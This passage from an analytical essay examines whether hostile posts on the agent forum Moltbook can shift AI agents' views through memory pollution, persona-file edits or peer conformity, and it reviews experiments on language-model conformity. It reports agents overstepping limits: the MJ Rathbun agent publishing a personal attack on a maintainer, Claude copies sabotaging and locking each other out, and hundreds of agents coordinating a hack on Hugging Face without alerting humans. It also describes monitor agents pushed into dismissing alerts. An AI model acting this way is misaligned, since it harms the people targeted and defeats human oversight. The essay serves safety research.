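The second route is saved memory. OpenClaw agents keep notes in files that they reread later, and the default persona file encourages them to update these notes. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* describes how text that an agent reads during a background visit can enter the session it shares with its owner, pass into long-term memory and influence its later behavior. An agent that saved "humans exploit us" as a fact would start later sessions with that claim, perhaps without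 any record that it came from a stranger's post. But an agent could equally save a note that "evil" is a troll.

No published case shows a Moltbook agent whose saved notes turned it against humans. *Behavioral Determinants* compared agents with and without memory, but on other behaviour. Under cautious rules, the agent with memory posted in four communities and the one without posted in 11. Under freer rules, the agent with memory posted in eight and the one without posted in five. With one agent per condition and results in opposite directions, it's hard to conclude anything about memory's effect.

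The third route, an edit to the persona file, may be the most serious because OpenClaw puts this file in the model's instructions at the start of every session and gives it high priority. An agent that wrote a grievance into the file would follow it as an instruction from then on. But the default file includes an instruction to tell the owner about any change, so an attentive owner could undo it.

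The best-known possible case is MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that contributed code to scientific software. In early 2026, it published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used Python library. Shambaugh later printed the agent's persona file, which its anonymous operator had shared, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." It also included an invitation for the agent to keep updating the file.

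The operator did not know when that passage was added to the file, but had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that some of the changes happened there. If so, time on the forum helped lead the agent to treat a human's refusal as bullying. But the operator had an obvious reason to blame the forum, and no earlier versions of the file are publicly known. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest that a human wrote them. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, and he thinks its file probably combined the operator's lines with the agent's own edits.

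Even if Moltbook did change the file, this isn't a clear case of an agent adopting anti-human views. The line warns about both humans and AIs, and another line tells the agent not to be "an asshole". The case shows how a small change in an agent's attitude could harm a particular person even if the agent doesn't believe humanity should end.

A forum could also affect the weights of future models if developers trained on its posts. Brach and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Moltbook posts. They asked the original and trained versions questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes, and another model scored the answers for alignment out of 100. The original model scored 93, and the three versions trained on Moltbook scored 91, 80 and 93 as the training became more intensive. Versions trained on the same number of Reddit posts scored 93, 75 and 87. The margins of error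 are wide, but Moltbook posts don't seem to have lowered alignment more than ordinary human posts did.

### The study that is missing

To find out whether time on the forum weakened agents' opposition to anti-human views, researchers would need to follow the same agents before and after they saw hostile posts, and know each agent's model and persona file. *Behavioral Determinants* had much of what this requires because its researchers set up all the agents themselves. But they locked the persona files so agents couldn't edit them, reported averages for the whole week, and didn't measure views of humans. They recommend a follow-up in which agents can edit their own files.

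Such a study could begin by asking each agent the same questions about humans several times, to measure how much its answers normally vary. Half of the agents would then get a feed containing posts like the manifesto, and the other half would get the same feed without those posts. After a few weeks, the researchers would repeat the questions. If the first group had become more hostile, they could clear those agents' sessions, then clear their saved notes, and finally restore their original persona files, repeating the questions after each step. The researchers could tell where the hostility had been stored by which step removed it.

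The existing archives allow only a weaker test. A researcher could find agents that wrote about humans before commenting on the manifesto and compare the stance of their writing, rather than its subject, before and after. Few agents will qualify, because most joined after the manifesto appeared. The archives also can't show whether an owner rewrote an agent's persona file or switched its model in between. Experiments on conformity avoid these problems by controlling what each model sees, but they usually last only a few exchanges, while an agent on Moltbook could return for weeks.

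## In controlled tests, does pressure from other agents wear down trained behaviour?

In controlled tests, models do give way to other models, but how far they move depends heavily on the answer the group gives. When a unanimous group answers factual questions wrongly, a typical model gets wrong between an eighth and a third of the questions it answers correctly alone. Models seem to resist better when the group's answer is harmful or far from anything they would have said themselves. That is mildly encouraging about agents reading the manifesto, although most of these experiments used exam questions, word choices or political opinions rather than hostile posts.

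### How researchers measure conformity

Many of the experiments copy one that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 32% of the time. Experiments on language models often replace the actors with a list of answers, supposedly from other participants, that appears in the prompt before the question.

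The usual measure is the conformity rate, which is how often a model switches to the group's wrong answer on questions it answers correctly alone. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right alone and switches to the group's wrong answer on 20 of those 80, its conformity rate is 20/80, or 25%. The 20 questions it got wrong alone don't count, because it had no correct answer to give up.

Not every study uses exactly this definition. BenchForm, an early test introduced in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), counts any wrong answer as conformity. If the model in the example also switched to a different wrong answer on four questions, BenchForm would score it 24/80, or 30%. The difference may be small in practice, since *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that models that abandoned their answers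 mostly switched to the option the group had named.

A low conformity rate isn't always good, because a model that never yields will also reject its peers when they are right. The same paper argues that instructing a model to favour its own answer makes it dismiss good and bad advice alike. Stubbornness is welcome when other agents promote human extinction, but unhelpful when one of them points out a flaw in the agent's code.

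### Tests with unanimous groups

BenchForm contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions taken from a set of hard reasoning problems. In the simplest version, six other agents give the same wrong answer and the model answers last. In another, the six agents answer correctly for five rounds, which gives the model some reason to trust them, and then all answer incorrectly.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) used seven wrong peers and nine sets of questions, including a text version of Asch's lines. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) gave models ten sentences with a missing word, and repeated each one 100 times with the model alone and 100 times with each size of group. The repetition separates the group's influence from the ordinary variation in a model's answers. But the sentences had no single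 right answer, so the study measured how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose the group's word.

| Study | Models | Peers | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | The largest models from five families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 1 | Average conformity rate of 23.5% (range 10.0% to 39.7%) |
| Weng and colleagues | The same models | 6, who had been right before | 5, then 1 | Average conformity rate of 31.3% (range 15.3% to 44.4%) |
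| Soffer and colleagues | 12 open-weight models | 7 | 1 | Average conformity rate of 13.3% |
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon | 10 | 1 | A shift of 49 points toward a word the model often chose anyway, and of 0 toward a word with a distant meaning |

Small models yielded to pressure most often. In BenchForm's one-round test, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 abandoned 95.3% of its correct answers, while the 72-billion version abandoned 28.9%. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B had a rate of 40.8%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without Llama 3.2 3B, the average would fall to about 10.8%. An owner who runs hundreds of agents on the cheapest available model may therefore have agents that are unusually easy to sway.

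BenchForm's models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are better at spotting an unreliable source. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a Claude model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four other agents. One of the four lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model. In runs with higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. However, the model could catch the liar by comparing reports, a check that isn't available to an agent reading a manifesto.

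### Bigger groups and friendlier labels

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that, in the newest models, one other participant was enough to shift a model's choice by 22 points toward a word that was already plausible to the model. The effect grew as the number of other participants rose to five, but changed by less than three points between five and ten. GPT-6 Sol conformed slightly less with ten. The shift also varied considerably between models. With ten participants, it was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

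Unanimity seems to matter more than the size of the majority. Weng and colleagues kept six peers in the prompt but varied how many of them agreed, and saw the sharpest change between five and six. Their most striking figures come from a version in which the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds and were now right. The rate at which Llama 3 70B refused their good advice fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three. Because the model was distrusting agents with a bad record, this isn't evidence of yielding to a wrong crowd.

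Conformity also depended on how the prompt described the peers. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, the average conformity rate rose from 13.3% to 17.4% when the prompt described the seven wrong peers as AI assistants like the model itself. When it described them as humans, the rate was 11.8%, too close to the baseline to count as a difference. Even a meaningless label affected conformity. Models that the prompt had assigned to "Group Blue" conformed 16.4% of the time to a blue majority and 4.2% to a green one.

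"Evil" used the same kind of appeal when it wrote "We are the new gods", addressing its readers as fellow AIs. The effect in the experiment was only about four points, and the same effect would help an objector like profwhiskers, who also spoke as an AI.

### What one dissenter does

In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one of the actors in the group gave the right answer. People apparently found it much easier to disagree with the group once somebody else had done so. An agent that objects in a hostile thread is in roughly the same position as that actor.

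Language models don't seem to get the same help. Soffer and colleagues added a correct ally to the wrong majority and varied which group the ally and the majority belonged to. These figures are averages over their three kinds of label (blue or green, AI or human, and model family).

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
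| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Nearly all of a Moltbook thread fits the top row, because the hostile agents, the objectors and the reader are all supposed to be AIs. In that row, an ally from the same group changed the rate by a negligible 0.3 points. An ally from the other group increased conformity, as if the outsider's support had discredited the right answer. This effect was weakest when the groups were AIs and humans, so it may matter little when a human speaks up for humans.

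BenchForm also includes a result in which a dissenter seemed to increase conformity rather than reduce it. When one of six peers disagreed with the others, Qwen2 72B's conformity rate reportedly rose from 30.0% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues label this the trusted-peer version, but 30.0% is the model's score with distrusted peers, and its score with trusted peers was 30.5%. If the label is a mistake, the result is not evidence about the effect of a correct ally.

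The allies in these tests gave only an answer, while objecting agents on Moltbook often gave a reason. An experiment in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) suggests that reasons can help. The researchers had 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B act as security monitors, which had to either escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. After 15 rounds, they replaced some copies with agents that always voted to dismiss. In one scenario, the remaining agents' dismissal rate rose by 21 points when they could see only each other's decisions, but fell by 2 points when they could also read each other's one-sentence reasons. The difference was in the same direction in all eight pairs of runs.

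Of the results here, this result gives the most reason to hope that objections help. But most of the group was still honest in those runs, so the agents were reading reasons from several well-behaved peers. In another scenario, with six committed agents out of 12, visible reasons delayed dismissal from taking over but did not prevent it.

Two other experiments show how easily a group can ignore a minority. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) instructed two agents in a group of ten to think as individuals. The other eight didn't start doing so, and the two ended up talking mostly about group harmony themselves. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong choice, and the facts needed to correct it were each given to only one member. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to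 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts got nearly everything right. A group could fail because a member never mentioned its fact or because the others gave it too little weight.

### Facts, opinions and harmful requests

A model that gives in over a logic puzzle won't necessarily give in over whether to kill everyone. The word-choice experiment offers indirect evidence of this, because Rajasekaran and Vasileiou varied how far the group's word was in meaning from the model's favourite. With ten participants, models moved on average by 30 points toward words they had never written but that meant nearly the same, and by 24 points toward words that shared only part of the meaning. They didn't move at all toward words that changed the sentence's meaning, whatever the size of the group.

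"Humans should be exterminated" is presumably far from what a safety-trained model would say, while "agents deserve some independence" is much closer. If the pattern found for words also holds for values, which is not guaranteed, the manifesto's supporters would have little effect and the "awakening" posts would have more.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) compares facts with safety more directly, by testing nine models over three turns of persuasion on general-knowledge questions and multiple-choice safety questions. After three turns of misleading arguments, GPT-4o, the best of the nine, kept its correct answer on only 27.32% of the knowledge questions. It resisted much better on the safety questions. That fits the view that persuasion wears down safety training less easily than ordinary knowledge. But the safety questions have an answer key, which real moral disagreements lack, and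 GPT-4o is now an old model.

Groups have moved models furthest on opinions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two positions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism". At each step, the software picked one agent, showed it everyone else's position and asked which of the two it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, even of its own previous position. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of positions.

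They found that one formula described nearly all of the models. The chance that an agent picks position A is

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number m describes the group's current balance, from −1 (everyone supports B) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone supports A). The model's own preference for A is h, and β is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority.

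Suppose 45 of the 50 agents support B, so m is −0.8, and β is 2. If the model has a mild preference for A, with h at 0.2, the formula gives an 8% chance of choosing A. That is less than the 10% who already support A, so the group stays with B. The same agents would choose A 69% of the time if the group were evenly split. If h is 0.5 instead, the chance of choosing A is 23%. That is more than 10%, so support for A grows, which makes the next agent more likely to choose it, and the group eventually moves to A.

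A group can therefore get stuck on a view that its members wouldn't choose alone, but only if their own preference is weak enough. That was true of more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Groups of Gemma agents could get stuck on "biological sex classification" even though they leaned towards "gender self-identification". But they always came back to "renewable energy", even when they started out almost unanimous for "fossil fuels".

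De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned" because it has settled on the opposite of what its own members lean towards. The word makes the result sound more alarming than it is. Their pairs include cats against dogs, and a group of agents that lean towards cats but settle on dogs isn't dangerous. Whether a group could get stuck on the manifesto's position depends on how strongly models prefer human survival to human extinction. That preference is presumably at least as strong as the one for renewable energy, in which case a group shouldn't get stuck on extinction.

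The study also reports that more capable models follow the majority more closely, whereas BenchForm's larger models were more independent. Both findings could be true because the tasks differ. A more capable model is more likely to solve a reasoning problem, which gives it grounds to differ from the majority. A choice between two political labels has no correct answer, and the prompt gave the agents little information besides the others' opinions.

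### What happens after the hostile agents leave

Some groups stayed changed after the pressure ended. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their position, to a group of 50, then removed them. On gender, the 50 stayed on the side the stubborn agents had pushed. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change.

The security monitors mostly recovered. Magistrali and Shani replaced six committed agents with honest ones after either 5 or 30 rounds, and the group's average dismissal rate returned close to its original level in both cases. The group recovered less fully when they removed the six without replacing them. In all four of those runs, the remaining agents temporarily went back to dismissing nearly everything.

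The two studies don't really conflict. Like the groups that went back to renewable energy, the monitors followed their peers a little too weakly for a bad habit to sustain itself. This was true even though their instructions rewarded them for matching each other, which put them under more pressure to agree than agents on a forum would be. But the monitor tests used only one small model, and only borderline alerts that it was defensible to dismiss.

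### Yielding in words and yielding in action

An agent that starts to sound like its peers may not have changed its position. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) put neutral agents in a network with a persistent, biased minority and tracked their numerical opinions and written reasons. The opinions shifted, but the wording of the reasons shifted more, which made the group look more united than it was. A Moltbook agent that borrows the manifesto's vocabulary may likewise disagree with its conclusion, which is hard to tell from the comment alone.

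It is more worrying that an agent can behave badly among other agents even if none of them has argued for anything harmful. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting jobs on one shared program. Each was to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. The copies soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and every model tested resorted to sabotage. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the conflict was still unresolved after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked out the rest. Presumably, these agents would still have been as polite in conversation as they usually are.

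Agents went much further in a real incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, calls the attack a "multi-day hack". In Gizmodo's summary of that report, agents justified their actions by pointing to their peers. Very few considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent told itself "That's not my task" after noticing exposed passwords or keys.

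This wasn't an experiment and had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the agents would have done the same alone. Unlike agents on Moltbook, they also shared a goal that rewarded breaking into things. Still, it is the clearest case of agents on a message board joining in harmful action, and there were almost no objections.

### The argument that safety must decline

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a society of agents can't keep improving itself, stay isolated from humans and remain safe all at once. This is a much stronger claim than any of these experiments support. The paper uses Moltbook as its main example, so it matters whether the argument applies there.

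They start from an ideal distribution of outputs, π*, which gives each possible text the probability it would have under human safety standards. P_t is the distribution of the agents' actual outputs in round t. They measure how unsafe the agents are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, D(π*‖P_t), which is zero when the distributions match and grows as the agents become less likely to produce texts that are probable under π*.

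In each round, the agents write a batch of N texts, and every agent then retrains only on that batch. Since no new information about human standards comes in, a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that the agents can't know more about those standards after a round than before it. Rare kinds of safe behaviour are also likely to go missing. If a particular kind makes up a share p of the agents' outputs, the chance that it doesn't appear in the batch is (1 − p)^N. That chance is about 37% for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 outputs and a batch of 1,000 texts. The researchers assume that whatever is missing from the batch becomes less likely in the next round, so over many rounds the rare safe behaviours fade and the divergence grows.

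The argument's weak point is the step from "can't improve" to "must get worse". The inequality rules out a gain in information but allows the amount to stay the same. To show a decline, the researchers must also assume that behaviours missing from the training data fade, which they don't prove. That may often be true, but a model that trains on many ordinary refusals could well keep its ability to make an unusual one. The formal result is accordingly that such a system "typically" moves toward degradation, which is a milder claim than the paper's subtitle, where safety is "always vanishing".

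The assumptions also describe something quite different from Moltbook.

| What the argument assumes | What happens on Moltbook |
|---|---|
| Agents retrain in every round, so their weights change | Reading and posting leave the weights alone and change only the text that the model receives |
| Agents learn only from what other agents write | Agents also receive persona files, their owners' messages and material from the rest of the internet |
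| No correction arrives from outside | Owners, the site and the models' developers can all step in |

The first difference is enough to make the argument fail, because if the weights stay the same, there is no training step in which a rare safe behaviour could fade. The model will respond to the same input with the same probabilities in June as in January. The theorem doesn't cover changes to an agent's context, notes or persona file. It would be more relevant if a developer repeatedly trained new models only on posts by old ones.

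Wang and colleagues also ran experiments, one of which is closer to a forum. They let agents based on Qwen3-8B interact for 20 rounds in two set-ups. In one, the agents retrained on questions they had written for each other. In the other, they talked and saved summaries in a memory, roughly as an OpenClaw agent keeps notes. After each round, the researchers tried to provoke harmful answers with 50 requests and a standard automated attack. With retraining, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. With memory alone, it rose less, but the agents' truthfulness fell more.

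The attack was already producing quite harmful answers, with a score of 3.6, before the agents had spoken to each other. The experiment therefore shows a weak defence becoming somewhat weaker, not well-behaved agents turning hostile, and no agent in it argued for a harmful view. The fall in truthfulness may be more relevant to Moltbook, since an agent that summarises other agents' claims in its notes could pick up their errors in the same way.

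The paper's evidence from Moltbook consists of selected threads. In one, titled "Destruction of Human Civilization", some agents described their participation as "academic exploration" and added to the plan. In another, WinWard's "Wake the Machine", commenters praised a call for AI autonomy. The researchers present these threads as a decline, but they don't show any agent refusing at first and then giving in. The later commenters may just have been different agents. The researchers also interpret an agent's repeated reply of "Insightful architecture", under a post about overthrowing humanity, as a sign of mental collapse, but it looks like ordinary comment spam.

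### From the laboratory to a single comment

An agent that reads the manifesto on Moltbook and leaves one comment is in a different situation from any of these test subjects, mainly because it doesn't have to answer. Conformity tests nearly always demand a choice, and De Marzo and colleagues told their agents to reply with one of two positions and nothing else. Feng and colleagues found that agents on the forum tended to leave hostile threads alone. Some models that yield in a test might not have replied at all if they had had the option.

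The replies to the manifesto were also mixed, so the agent doesn't face a unanimous group. But agents respond to the opinions they can see, so a few accounts that post often can look like a majority. A script that posts "No more humans" thousands of times, or a vote count in the tens of thousands, might have some of the effect of a real crowd. The experiments used lists of individual answers, so they didn't test the influence of a vote count.

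A short visit protects an agent less than one might hope, since the first turn of persuasion had the largest effect in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. But strangers have less influence than trusted peers. In BenchForm, Llama 3 70B had a conformity rate of 14.7% with peers it had never met, 33.9% after they had been right once and 44.4% after they had been right five times. "Evil" had no such record of being right with most of its readers.

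Many of the experiments also switched off reasoning, which probably exaggerates how easily models yield. When Soffer and colleagues had models reason step by step before answering, average conformity halved, from 13.3% to 6.7%. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models were harder to persuade if they reasoned first, on both factual and subjective questions, though prompting an ordinary model to think step by step helped only slightly. Asking a model to double-check an answer it has already given is less reliable. Doing so cut Llama 3 70B's conformity with trusted peers from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

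A test usually ends when the model answers, but an agent may find its own comment in its context on its next visit. In 514 cases where other agents had influenced a model's answer, Weng and colleagues asked the model what it would choose if it could answer again. They tested two models. Llama 3 70B changed its answer in 59% of its cases and Qwen2 72B in 12%. Qwen2 nearly always denied that the others had influenced it. An agent built on a model like Qwen2 might keep defending a comment it wrote only because others in the thread had taken the same position.
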